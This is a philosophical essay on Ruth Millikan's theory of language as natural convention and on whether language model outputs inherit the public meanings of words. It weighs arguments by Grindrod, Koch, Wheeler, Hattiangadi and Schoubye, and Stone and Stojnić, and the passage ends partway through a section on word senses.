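# Ruth Millikan on Language as Natural Convention, and Whether Language Models Inherit Word Meanings

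## What gives a word its meaning, according to Millikan?

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, explains the meanings of words by asking why people go on using them. She argues that speakers copy their words from earlier speakers, and that a word keeps its meaning because the copying continues to serve both speakers and hearers. Millikan developed this account for human talk, with animal signals as a model. Language models are a new kind of case for it. When a chatbot writes "The bridge is closed", do the words mean what they mean when a person writes them?

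People often confuse three questions about a language model's words. The first is whether the words have their public meaning, which is what "The bridge is closed" means in English no matter who produces it. The second is whether the model means anything by them, as a road worker who puts up a sign means to keep drivers off the bridge. Philosophers call this speaker meaning. The third is whether the model's internal states, the numbers it computes to produce the sentence, represent the bridge or anything else in the world. The answers can differ. A tourist who knows no English might read the sentence aloud from a phrasebook, thinking it is a greeting. The tourist's words have their English meaning, but the tourist means something else by them.

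Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they run a program with a vast number of adjustable settings over an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. At each point, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings slightly so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The model thus learns the distribution of words, which is the pattern of contexts in which each one occurs. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the settings further using example answers, people's ratings of the model's own answers, or tasks that a program can check, such as sums and computer code. The finished model writes a sentence by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text so far.

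Millikan earned her doctorate at Yale in 1969, taught mainly at the University of Connecticut, and published the first full version of her theory, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, in 1984 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2019). *Language: A Biological Model* (2005) collects ten of her essays. In his *Review of Ruth Millikan, Language* (2006), the philosopher Brian Epstein sorts them into three rough groups: her basic picture of language and convention, the place of language in the mind, and standard problems such as speech acts.

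### Copying and precedent

Millikan's account starts from copying, which she calls reproduction. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (1998), reprinted in the 2005 book, she says that one act reproduces earlier acts if its form depends on theirs, so that if they had differed in certain respects, it would have differed accordingly. (The first chapter of the 1984 book has a more formal treatment.) A child in London says "bridge" because the people around her say it; if they had said "pont", she would say "pont". The copying can be indirect, as when one person trains or instructs another. A chain of uses, each copied from earlier ones, is a lineage.

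Two acts can look exactly alike and belong to different lineages, because lineage depends on an act's causes, not its resemblance to other acts. Millikan's example is a raised hand, which can be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier hand-raisings were its causes and models. The same goes for "bridge" the structure and "bridge" the card game. A person can therefore also do the conventional thing without following the convention. For example, someone who wears black to a funeral without having heard of the custom isn't following it, because they haven't copied anyone's funeral clothes.

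In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, a 1998 essay that became the first chapter of the 2005 book, Millikan sets two conditions for a "natural convention". People must reproduce the pattern, and it must spread partly through the weight of precedent, rather than because it does some job better than the alternatives would. The second condition excludes ordinary skills. An apprentice may copy a way of sharpening knives from a master, but the method lasts because it gives a sharp edge. One test is whether a different pattern would have done the same job if it had spread as widely. For words the answer is nearly always yes, since "pont" serves French speakers as well as "bridge" serves English speakers. Some cases are less clear. Millikan mentions the bowing and fingering habits of rival violin schools, which differ slightly in their musical effects but, taken as wholes, achieve much the same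 thing.

Philosophers had usually required more of a convention than this. David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) set the terms of the modern debate, treated conventions as regularities. The members of a group conform, expect one another to conform, and know that they do, and each has a reason to conform because the others do, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. *Language Conventions Made Simple* requires neither regular conformity nor this reasoning. Millikan points out that white clothes are conventional for tennis in many circles where nobody cares whether a player wears them. People also keep a conventional distance in conversation, though most don't know they learned to do it. They learned because others moved when they stood too close or too far away.

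Conventions also don't order anyone to do anything. A chess player could stop after any move and start playing dolls with the pieces. Etiquette or tournament rules might forbid this, but in Millikan's view the rules of chess only determine what would count as continuing the game. This matters for language because people often lie, joke, mishear and pick the wrong word. A word can keep its meaning without near-universal conformity, because its lineage can survive a great deal of misuse as long as enough of its members still give people a reason to copy them.

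### What keeps a word in use

Many conventions serve no particular purpose. Millikan allows that people imitate some of them blindly, and that useful convention shades into habit on one side and pageantry on the other. She thinks words are different because they have proper functions. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because earlier things of its kind did it and were reproduced for that reason. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, because ancestral hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and leave descendants with hearts. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) bases the notion on an item's history, not on its present properties or dispositions. A diseased heart therefore keeps its function even when it fails to pump, and can count as malfunctioning rather than merely doing something else.

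For words, the relevant history is one of learning. In *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2001), a short overview of her work, Millikan calls the proper function of a language form its stabilizing function: an effect that, when it occurs, encourages speakers to keep using the form and hearers to keep responding to it in the same way. If drivers who heard "The bridge is closed" never believed it or changed their route, people would stop telling them. If bridges were usually open when people called them closed, drivers would learn to ignore the sentence. The sentence and its usual response persist because enough drivers believe it and enough speakers are right. Speakers need not have copied the whole sentence from anywhere. They copy its words and grammatical pattern, which perform their functions together.

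Millikan's standard illustration is the grammatical moods. The indicative ("The bridge is closed") has the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, the imperative ("Close the bridge") of getting them to do what the speaker directs, and the interrogative ("Is the bridge closed?") of getting a true answer. Each persists because speakers and hearers both benefit from it often enough. A hearer who obeys an imperative may get a reward, and Millikan remarks that pleasing the speaker is usually reward enough. She compares this to birdsong. Evolution has fitted a bird's song and the response of other birds of its species to each other, and learning does the same for speakers and hearers.

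An odd consequence is that the hearer takes part in the convention. When someone tells a driver that the bridge is closed, the speaker starts a conventional pattern, and the driver completes it by believing what she hears. Millikan accepts this, although nobody chooses what to believe. The driver learned to move from those words to that belief from a community in which others did the same. If earlier hearers had responded differently, speakers would have spoken differently, and she would have learned a different habit.

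According to Millikan, a language form needs to perform its stabilizing function only in some critical mass of cases. There is no fixed percentage, because the number needed depends on how much success benefits speakers and hearers compared with how much failure harms them. She notes that the eye-blink reflex may go off more often for harmless stimuli than for objects that would have hit the eye, yet its function is still to protect the eye. Similarly, a child keeps teasing for things because the parents give in now and then. Nobody has to intend the function or know about it, either. A small child's "More juice!" may have the function of making a parent believe that the child wants juice, even though the child has no concept of belief. Millikan therefore rejects theories that ground the meanings of words in speakers' intentions.

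### How a sentence comes to be true or false

"Hello!" has a function but no truth condition, since nobody can say it falsely. To explain what gives a sentence like "The bridge is closed" a truth condition as well, Millikan uses the example of honey bees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction and distance that the watching bees then fly depend on the angle and shape of the dance. If all goes well, they reach the flowers and bring back food for the larvae.

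On Millikan's account, the dance is a representation because of how it achieves these effects, not merely because it has them; the heart circulates blood without representing anything. The dance leads bees to nectar because possible dances correspond one-to-one to possible locations, and because bees respond in a way that fits this correspondence. In symbols, a rule *f* takes each dance *d* to a place *f*(*d*), and the dance is true if there is nectar at *f*(*d*). Here *f* is the rule by which past dances had to match locations in order to guide bees to food. When something disturbs the match, the dance sends bees to the wrong place, and Millikan calls such a dance literally false.

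The bees also need oxygen to reach the flowers, but the dance does not represent oxygen. In the *Introduction* to *Millikan and Her Critics*, a volume of essays with Millikan's replies, Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain on her behalf that the dance varies with the location of the nectar, not with the oxygen, and that a signal represents only the conditions that figure in such a mapping. Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain meaning and representation by functions acquired through selection or learning.

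A hearer who responds to "The bridge is closed" in the normal English way will form a true belief only if the bridge is closed. The semantic rules of English map the sentence to that condition. Replacing "bridge" with "tunnel", or "closed" with "open", changes the condition in a systematic way. Millikan holds that the truth condition of the whole sentence comes first and that what a single word refers to is abstracted from it, which reverses the usual order of explanation. Imperatives are mapped too, but to what the hearer is to bring about.

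### A word's function and its speaker's purpose

All the functions so far belong to things with ancestors, and Millikan calls them direct proper functions. A thing without ancestors can also have a function, which Ryder and colleagues explain with the example of a chameleon. The mechanism that changes the colour of its skin has the direct proper function of matching the skin to the surface underneath and so hiding the animal. On a surface that no chameleon has ever sat on, the mechanism may produce a pattern that has never existed before. That pattern still has the function of hiding this animal here and now. This is a derived proper function, because it comes from the purpose of whatever produced the pattern and not from a history of copying the pattern itself.

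An utterance usually has both a stabilizing function and a derived function. Its words and grammar inherit their stabilizing functions from their lineages, and these functions are roughly its literal meaning. Its derived function comes from the speaker's purpose in producing it. The two agree in the exchanges that keep a language going. For example, the road worker wants drivers to believe that the bridge is closed, and the stabilizing function of the sentence is to give them a true belief that it is closed.

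A speaker's purpose can also conflict with the function of the words. Millikan imagines someone who says "Open the door" with a booby trap fixed above it, wanting only to make the victim set off the trap. The imperative still has the function of getting the hearer to open the door, because of its history. Similarly, the indicative has the function of producing a true belief, but a smuggler who tells the police that an open bridge is closed uses it to produce a false one. His lie works only because the words keep their ordinary function. According to Millikan, words also keep their public function when the speaker misunderstands them.

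### Does selection carry over to words?

The philosopher Emma Borg admires the theory's scope, but in a footnote to *Millikan, Meaning, and Minimalism* (2018) she doubts whether its central notion, what something was selected for, extends properly from biology to language. Millikan's own texts partly answer this doubt. Millikan denies that all proper functions come from genes and says explicitly that those of words do not. Her definition requires that something be copied and that the copying continue because of what earlier copies did, and learning can meet both conditions.

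Whether a given word survives because of its effect on hearers is a question of fact, and Borg's suspicion still has some force here, since words might last through habit, fashion or prestige instead. It is hard to believe that "bridge" would have survived if it had never made anyone think of bridges. The case for this kind of explanation is much weaker for a filler phrase or a fashionable synonym.

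Borg's main argument concerns what she calls domains, the regions of use within which a sign has its function. She uses an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says "There is a garage around the corner." The driver will gather that the garage is open, but it is unclear whether that is part of what the sentence means. The sentence regularly conveys this among stranded drivers, but not in a conversation about village amenities. Borg reads Millikan as distinguishing signs by their functions and functions by their domains, and asks how domains are to be distinguished. Without an independent answer, one could define domains so narrowly that almost anything becomes part of the literal meaning, or that "baby" in two sentences counts as two different signs.

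The example of the raised hand suggests a reply. Which convention a use belongs to depends on the earlier uses that served as its models, so no theorist has to draw the boundary. Two uses of "baby" are uses of one word if speakers learned both from the same earlier uses. In the garage example, the question is whether the passer-by is reproducing an established way of telling drivers where to find petrol, or is combining familiar words and leaving the driver to work out the rest. This is a question about causes, though it is often hard to answer, and the answer may be a bit of both. Millikan accepts that the line between conventional meaning and what hearers work out for themselves is vague. Borg objects that this vagueness threatens the distinction between lying and misleading, since it may be unclear whether a passer-by who knew that the garage was shut told a lie. The problem is real, but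 it affects the edges of a sentence's meaning. "The bridge is closed" may leave it unsettled whether pedestrians can cross, but the sentence is still about a bridge.

Epstein finds the idea of natural convention plausible but the definition too quick. He points out that all reproduced behaviour relies on precedent of some sort, so Millikan must have a special sort in mind. She suggests that people count a pattern as conventional only if they think it unlikely to arise without precedent. But driving on the right is conventional and lighting fires by rubbing sticks is not, even though driving on the right might well arise more readily without precedent. The phrase "think it unlikely" also brings beliefs into an account that was supposed to do without them. And a person can treat precedent as evidence. Someone who washes floors with ammonia because others do, trusting that they have tried the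 alternatives and found it best, is hardly following a mere convention.

Millikan can still use the test of whether another pattern would have served as well if it had spread as widely. The test requires no beliefs and does not depend on how likely a pattern was to arise. By this test, driving on the right is clearly a convention. The test is less decisive about fire-lighting, since striking flints would also work, and the ammonia case may need a further condition on why people follow the precedent. So Epstein has a point about convention in general. Words, however, are close to the ideal case for Millikan, because nobody says "bridge" in the belief that earlier speakers compared it with other sounds and found it the best one for bridges.

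More fundamentally, Epstein sees too little argument for identifying stabilizing functions with a kind of meaning, even if expressions have such functions. Millikan can defend the identification only indirectly because, as Ryder and colleagues explain, she offers "proper function" as a theoretical definition, to be judged by how much it explains, and not as an analysis of what people ordinarily have in mind. It explains a fair amount, including how a word can keep its meaning when people lie, joke or make mistakes, and how a sentence can be false without being meaningless. A sceptic could accept all of that and still insist that meaning requires something more, such as a mind that understands the words. But anyone who accepts the identification can treat public meaning as a matter of historical fact, open to evidence about who copied which words from whom and why the copying continued.

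## Does a language model copy words in a way that passes on their meaning?

A common criticism of language models is that they only copy. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a program trained only on the forms of words cannot learn what they mean. The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), retells their story of a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus comes to use "coconut" exactly as they do, but it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with any coconut. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability, much as a parrot repeats sounds.

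For Millikan, though, words come to have meanings through copying, and a child also repeats what other people say. To count against a model on her theory, the criticism must be that the model copies the forms of words for reasons unconnected with what those words do for speakers and hearers. It is hard to say whether Millikan would accept that criticism. Her CV of November 2024 lists no publication or lecture with language models in its title, and the arguments that follow are by other philosophers.

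### Grindrod's argument

The most direct application of her theory comes from Jumbly Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, leaves aside whether models are intelligent or conscious and asks only whether their output is meaningful use of language. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A use of a word is meaningful if the word's stabilizing function (the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it) helps explain why the word was reproduced on that occasion.
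2. The text for pre-training is a record of people using words for purposes, so the places where a word occurs depend partly on its function.
3. In learning to predict that text, a model becomes sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word.
4. Those factors then help determine which words the model produces.

It follows that the stabilizing function helps explain the model's output, and that the output is meaningful.

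The argument depends mostly on the claim about what models pick up in training. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a hidden factor that leaves traces in the data. Sales of ice cream and cases of sunburn rise and fall together because both depend on the weather, and a program trained only on those two sets of figures could end up tracking the weather. Grindrod points to signs that something similar happens with words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined a network that represented each word as a point in a space of many dimensions. "Man" lay in roughly the same direction and at the same distance from "woman" as "king" did from "queen", though nothing in the training text marked any word as masculine or feminine. In 2019 other researchers trained a second program to extract grammatical information from the internal numbers of BERT, an early language model. The program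 could identify, for example, parts of speech and which expressions in a passage referred to the same thing.

Gender and grammar are not themselves functions in Millikan's sense. But people choose "queen" over "king" partly because of what each word will make a hearer think, so a model that tracks the difference is tracking something that bears on why people used the word. This is enough, because the argument is only that the function is part of the explanation.

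### One sentence from four producers

Suppose that "The bridge is closed" comes from four producers. An ant crawling across a beach leaves a track that happens to have the shape of the sentence. (The ant comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose ant traced a caricature of Winston Churchill.) A bigram model, a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it, produces the sentence because people often write "bridge" after "the", "is" after "bridge" and "closed" after "is". A large language model writes it in reply to a question about a route. A road worker says it to a driver.

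| Producer | Copied from earlier uses? | Because of precedent? | Because the words serve speakers and hearers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No | No | No |
| Bigram model | The words and neighbouring pairs, but not the sentence pattern | Yes | Only in that people had reasons for writing the text |
| Large language model | The words and the sentence pattern | Yes | Yes, according to Grindrod, by way of the record of past uses |
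| Person | The words and the sentence pattern | Yes | Yes, partly through the speaker's own dealings with hearers |

The ant is clearly not copying the word, because it would have walked the same way if English speakers had always said "pont". Both programs would have written "pont" in that case. They pass Millikan's test of precedent more clearly than most people do, because the only reason either writes "bridge" rather than some other string of letters is that people wrote "bridge".

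It is less clear whether the bigram model's output is meaningful. Grindrod denies that it is, because the model's analysis of the text is too shallow to capture why people used the words they did. But his first premise requires more than Millikan does. On her definition, a word gets its function from what earlier copies did, so a new instance only has to be copied from them. The bigram model copies "closed" from people, who kept using the word because it served them. By this standard, even this crude model's individual words have their public meanings, and so do the words a parrot learned from its owner. Similarly, if a medieval scribe who knew no Greek copied a Greek manuscript letter by letter because the abbot told him to, the words in his copy would still have their original meanings.

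The bigram model fails at the level of the sentence. Millikan holds that the truth condition belongs to the sentence as a whole, and that grammatical patterns have lineages and functions just as words do. The bigram model doesn't copy those patterns. Given "The keys to the cabinet", it continues with whatever usually follows "cabinet", quite possibly "is", because it uses only the previous word. When it produces a well-formed sentence, the form is largely luck, so the model is closer to the ant in this respect.

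Large language models do much better here. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys experiments in which researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to "are" and "is" after phrases like the one about the keys. Across many constructions, modern models' predictions follow the structure of the sentence and not just the nearest noun. In one experiment, models trained only on sentences in which the verb stood next to its subject still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. In another, a model got worse at agreement after researchers erased the information about singular and plural from its internal activity, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. So when a large language model writes "The bridge is closed", it is plausibly reproducing an English sentence pattern as well as four English words.

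Seeing more of the context also helps settle which word a program is producing. "Bridge" the structure and "bridge" the card game belong to different lineages, and a program that sees only the preceding "the" draws on both at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how a larger model avoids this. Its attention mechanism uses information from earlier words to process the current one, so "bank" near "water", "mud" and "fish" is processed as the side of a river. In a reply about traffic, then, the past uses of "bridge" that shaped the output were probably mostly about structures, not cards. On Millikan's account, a word's identity depends on this history, so the "bridge" in the reply would be the word for the structure.

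Grindrod concedes that a word's function explains its use differently in models and in people. A child goes on saying "juice" because saying it gets her juice. Pre-training involves no hearer, and it adjusts the model in the same way whether or not anyone would have believed or obeyed the sentence. The word's usefulness explains the model's use of it only because it explains why people used it in the training text. Grindrod suggests that models may meet the conditions for meaningful use in a "non-human way". That seems right for public meaning, since the scribe's copying also depends only indirectly on the usefulness of Greek. A model does, however, depend on people who have used the words successfully.

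### Does copying through statistics count?

Koch reaches a similar conclusion about names without relying on Millikan. He starts from Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to whoever first received it, and that later speakers inherit this reference when they learn the name from one another. Koch imagines Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She has learned nothing true about him, but she can ask who he is and whether the story is right, and her questions are about Obama. Reference therefore doesn't require knowledge of the name's bearer, which the octopus was supposed to lack.

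Kripke also required a new speaker to intend to use the name as the people she got it from used it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but he argues that the condition serves only to keep new uses continuous with old ones, and that a model's design ensures this continuity. Pre-training fits the model to use a name as it was used in the text, and the model could not decide to call an aardvark Napoleon instead. His claim covers only what the names themselves stand for, not what a model might mean by them. He also accepts that it depends on how developers happen to train models, since someone could build a system that deviated from human usage.

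Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that this misdescribes the training. He says a model uses the texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, and does not process them as sentences. He compares this to estimating how often "and" occurs in an average philosophy book by counting the "and"s in the books on his shelves. Kant and A. J. Ayer expressed propositions in those books, but that is irrelevant to the count. Similarly, he thinks it is irrelevant to the probabilities that people referred to Obama in their posts, so the chain from Obama to the model is broken.

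Wheeler supports his description partly with ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. These answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot's account of itself draws on published descriptions, not on inspection of its own processing. But the objection doesn't depend on them, and surely nobody reads and understands the texts on the model's behalf during training.

The comparison with counting is misleading in one way, because counting "and"s produces a number, not another "and". A model uses its statistics to produce more words, and the forms of those words depend on the forms in the text. Millikan's definition of reproduction requires just this dependence and doesn't specify a mechanism. It also doesn't matter that the model's "bridge" can't be traced to one particular earlier "bridge". A child's usually can't either, since she has heard the word from many people and her use depends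 on them together.

Wheeler could reply that the real problem is that what the writers were talking about is irrelevant to the count. The number of "and"s would be the same if the books had been about cookery, provided the word appeared as often. Researchers can now look inside trained models to partly answer whether the subject is equally irrelevant to a model's training.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained an auxiliary network to break down the model's internal activity into millions of components, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages and pictures of it. To check that it was not just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks,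 the researchers looked at when it was most active, and found that it reached its highest levels only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present in the input. Forcing the feature to ten times its normal maximum changed what the model wrote. When asked about its physical form, the model had previously answered that it was an AI and had none, but now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature, for transport infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes.

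No one programmed these features. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model learns to separate passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge because people go on to write different things about the two. The model would not learn a distinction that never helped it predict text. So, unlike a tally of "and"s, the model is shaped by what the writers were talking about, to the extent that this shows in their words. It is also a mistake to infer from a model's training on prediction that it can only predict words. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy" because it treats the task a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does.

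This evidence has limits. Researchers still dispute how faithfully auxiliary networks recover the features that a model uses. Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that such mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones, including simple word statistics and memorised passages. Memorised passages don't undermine inheritance, since they are the closest thing to the scribe's manuscript. A sceptic can also object that a feature which correlates with the bridge need not represent it, because any efficient summary of the text would contain some feature that correlates with it. But this objection concerns the model's internal states. For the words to inherit their public meaning, it is enough that the model reproduces earlier uses in a way that is sensitive to what they were about.

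A defender of Wheeler could object that the model responds only to patterns of words, so training would have produced exactly the same model if the patterns had been the same but the writers had meant something else, or nothing. Grindrod himself remarks that a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language with no interpretation would predict it impressively well. This is all true, but the same is true of any inheritance that passes through an intermediate link. A child inherits from its grandparents, even though their genes make no further difference to the child once the parents' genes are fixed. Likewise, the words' functions helped to produce the text, and the text helped to produce the model. A model trained on the uninterpreted language would copy just as skilfully, but it would have no meanings to pass on.

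Wheeler's position is closer to Koch's than the objection suggests. He writes that a program adjusted to so much data "has implicitly internalized a semantics", which is hard to reconcile with the "and"s. He also thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, although he attributes this to the purposes of the model's designers rather than to chains of copying.

### A duplicate without a history

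Wheeler also agrees with Koch that the meaning of a model's output depends on people having written the training texts. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate behaves just like him, but in Davidson's view it means nothing by its words. Wheeler imagines a language model that came about in the same way, with all the same settings as a real one but never trained. He holds that its sentences would not provide truths.

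Millikan's theory leads to the same verdict and explains it. When asked about the route, both machines write "The bridge is closed". If English speakers had said "pont" instead of "bridge", the trained model would have written "pont", but the accidental one would still have written "bridge". The accidental model has copied nothing, so its words belong to no lineage, and it is in the same position as the ant, however fluent it is. The octopus story and the talk of parrots both raise the question of how much a model understands, but inheritance depends on history rather than ability, and no test of performance could tell the two machines apart.

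Many people will find this hard to accept, because a driver who relied on the accidental machine would find it exactly as useful as the real one. It seems odd to say that only one of them writes English. Millikan's theory has the same consequence for functions of every kind. A heart assembled by lightning, for example, would pump blood without having the function of pumping it. Anyone who thinks that a thing's present abilities determine its function will reject the theory for that reason. The case doesn't affect the models people actually use, because they all learned from human text.

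### From models back to people

People can also copy words from models. If a person picks up a phrase from a chatbot and uses it with friends, the chatbot's output has served as a precedent, and on Millikan's account it is then part of the phrase's lineage like any other use. Grindrod briefly discusses this possibility for names. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans, he separates people who know the bearer of a name and can add to what others know about it from those who only use the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone alive today is in the second group when it comes to Aristotle, and models are in it for every name. Yet an influential historian who spread a falsehood about Aristotle could change the information that goes with his name, and Grindrod allows that a model with enough influence could do the same.

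A phrase wouldn't gain a stabilizing function just because chatbots led people to use it. People might adopt an adjective common in chatbot text because it was fashionable, and drop it a year later. The adjective would gain a function of its own only if people kept using it because of what it did for them and their hearers. A different problem would arise if new models learned mainly from text that older models had produced and no person had read. The words would still be reproduced, but their usefulness to speakers and hearers would explain less and less of the copying.

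## Can words keep their meaning when nobody intends it?

Even if a language model copies its words exactly as Millikan's theory requires, many philosophers would call its sentences meaningless because nobody meant anything by them. Their view goes back to Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained meaning in terms of what speakers intend. Suppose a road worker wants to keep drivers off a bridge. He could leave rubble at the entrance and let them conclude that the bridge is closed. If he instead tells them it is closed, he also intends them to recognize that he wants them to believe it, and to believe it partly for that reason. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance when he has an intention of this kind. Grice hoped to explain the public meanings of words in terms of what speakers mean.

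Critics found counterexamples to Grice's account, and some of his followers answered them by adding intentions about intentions, in some versions without end. Millikan finds it implausible that ordinary talk involves anything so elaborate. "Speech is a form of direct perception of whatever speech is about," she wrote in 1984. On her view, a driver who hears that the bridge is closed normally just comes to believe it, much as she would if she saw the barrier. She can consider what the speaker intends, but she does so mainly when something seems wrong. Millikan also points out that children begin to understand speech in their second year but pass standard tests of recognising another person's false belief only at about four.

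Even if conventions began with speakers' intentions, it wouldn't follow that every later use needs an intention behind it. As Grindrod points out, explaining how a community sets up a convention doesn't explain what it takes to follow it afterwards.

### What hearers have to work out

Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication, and the proper function of language*, keep Millikan's notion of proper function but side with Grice about conversation. In their example, Julia puts a piece of cheesecake in front of Henry and says "Eat!" Depending on the situation, she may be giving permission, encouraging him or ordering him. Millikan holds that hearers resolve ambiguities by identifying the family of earlier uses that the speaker is reproducing. On that view, if each of these forces is a separate convention, Henry must have learned many senses even for the simplest expressions.

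No list of senses would be long enough to cover every use of a word, either. "Now" in "I feel great now" can cover a minute or several years. Someone who turns down dinner with "I have eaten" misleads her host if she has eaten only a peanut. Henry could nibble one crumb, or keep the cake in the freezer for a month, and still do what he was literally asked to do. Origgi and Sperber conclude that hearers treat words as evidence and infer from them what the speaker means. They don't think the tests on children count against this, since recognising what someone means may be a separate ability that develops earlier than recognising a false belief.

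Millikan agrees that "understanding a language is never just decoding". She could say that Henry relies on what he knows about cake and hosts, and needn't think about Julia's mind. This is plausible for the crumb and the freezer, but less so in another of their cases, where Paul has just sneered at his own slice. Henry is looking at Paul when he hears Julia say "Eat!", and he realises at once that she is talking to Paul. It is hard to see how he does this without some idea of what Julia wants.

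But even if Origgi and Sperber are right about hearers, words still get their functions from their history. On their account, the proper function of "eat" is to give hearers evidence that the speaker's meaning includes a concept best evoked by "eat". The word has this function because earlier uses gave such evidence, so a language model's "eat" would inherit it too. If the model means nothing, the word will fail to perform its function but will still have it, just as a diseased heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it.

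Another objection concerns trust. Origgi and Sperber argue that hearers who automatically believed what they heard would be like people under hypnosis, whom speakers could easily exploit. The philosopher Pierre Jacob similarly argues that Millikan underestimates how much the interests of speakers and hearers differ. Millikan thinks cooperation mostly benefits everyone involved, so its evolution is no great mystery. Jacob, like Grice's other followers, treats understanding a sentence and accepting it as separate steps. A driver who thinks the road worker is lying still understands him, but on Millikan's account the driver's disbelief looks like a breakdown in communication.

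Borg notes, in describing Millikan's view, that hearers often don't believe what they are told. Millikan can reply that the indicative needs to produce true beliefs only often enough to keep people using it. This explains why the sentence keeps its function when a particular driver doubts it, but not what that driver has understood, which the Griceans explain better. Still, their account is about hearers, and a person who reads a chatbot's reply brings all the usual human abilities to it.

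### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Intentions matter more to the case of language models if the words themselves have no meaning without them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for this conclusion roughly as follows:

1. A string of letters has a meaning on a given occasion only if something settles which of many possible conventions applies to it.
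2. Only the producer's communicative intentions can settle that.
3. Language models have no such intentions.

To support the second step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect that most people would judge what she said to be false, which suggests that her intention decides which sense of "bat" she used. They then generalise, arguing that because sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and conventions are arbitrary, infinitely many possible languages could give the same string different meanings. Even within English, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. The intention need not be conscious. Sita has it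 as long as her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

They argue that models have nothing comparable. The program first splits text into pieces and gives each a number, and "bat" gets the same number whatever the writer was talking about. The same kind of network can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and it cannot detect that its numbers stand for language. Training only improves its predictions of the next number.

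A defender of Millikan would reject the second step, because a word's lineage can also settle which convention applies. "Bat" means a teapot in some possible languages, but nobody's use of those languages helped produce Sita's sentence. Her thought of an animal led her to reproduce a word she had learned from talk about animals. Her intention and the word's lineage give the same meaning, so the example can't show which of them fixes it.

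A word keeps its meaning in a slip of the tongue, even though the speaker intended neither the word nor its meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. This answer would be marked wrong in a quiz, because "rats" still means rats. If a word meant whatever the speaker was thinking of, the speaker would have said something true, or perhaps nothing at all. Stone and Stojnić draw on psychological models in which a thought activates several related words in a network and the most active one is spoken. In their view, the word a person has used depends on which item this process selects and on the chain of uses that leads back to its coining.

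Stone and Stojnić apply the same account to chatbots. They deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, even in people, whereas other defenders of chatbot meaning, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, credit ChatGPT with beliefs and intentions. Like Millikan, Stone and Stojnić emphasize history, but they don't rely on functions. They also hold that a chatbot merely acts in accord with linguistic conventions, as a chess program makes legal moves, because on the usual account taking part in a convention involves intentional coordination. But Millikan argues in *Language Conventions Made Simple* that conventions need no "rational underpinnings", so a program that reproduces a pattern because of precedent could count as following it.

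Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that words can have a meaning that their immediate producer didn't give them. If Sita reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat, the earlier speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* also preserves the meaning of the original. They deny that language models preserve meaning, because the same patterns of words would have produced the same model even if the words had meant something different. But the same is true of a photocopier, which would make the same copy of Carson's book whatever the marks on the page meant. The important difference is that a photocopier repeats a whole text while a model composes new ones, so the model must keep different lineages apart as it recombines words.

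### Which "bank"?

English has one word "bank" for rivers and another for money. They probably share a distant Germanic ancestor, but people have copied them separately for centuries. If a language model writes "She sat on the bank and fished," what makes its "bank" the river word?

The model only starts with the single number that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, then adds information from the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates two senses of "racket", one from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand and the other from a Middle English imitation of noise. Some occurrences have "serve" and "fault" nearby and others have "din" and "banging", so the model has to represent the two groups differently to predict these neighbours.

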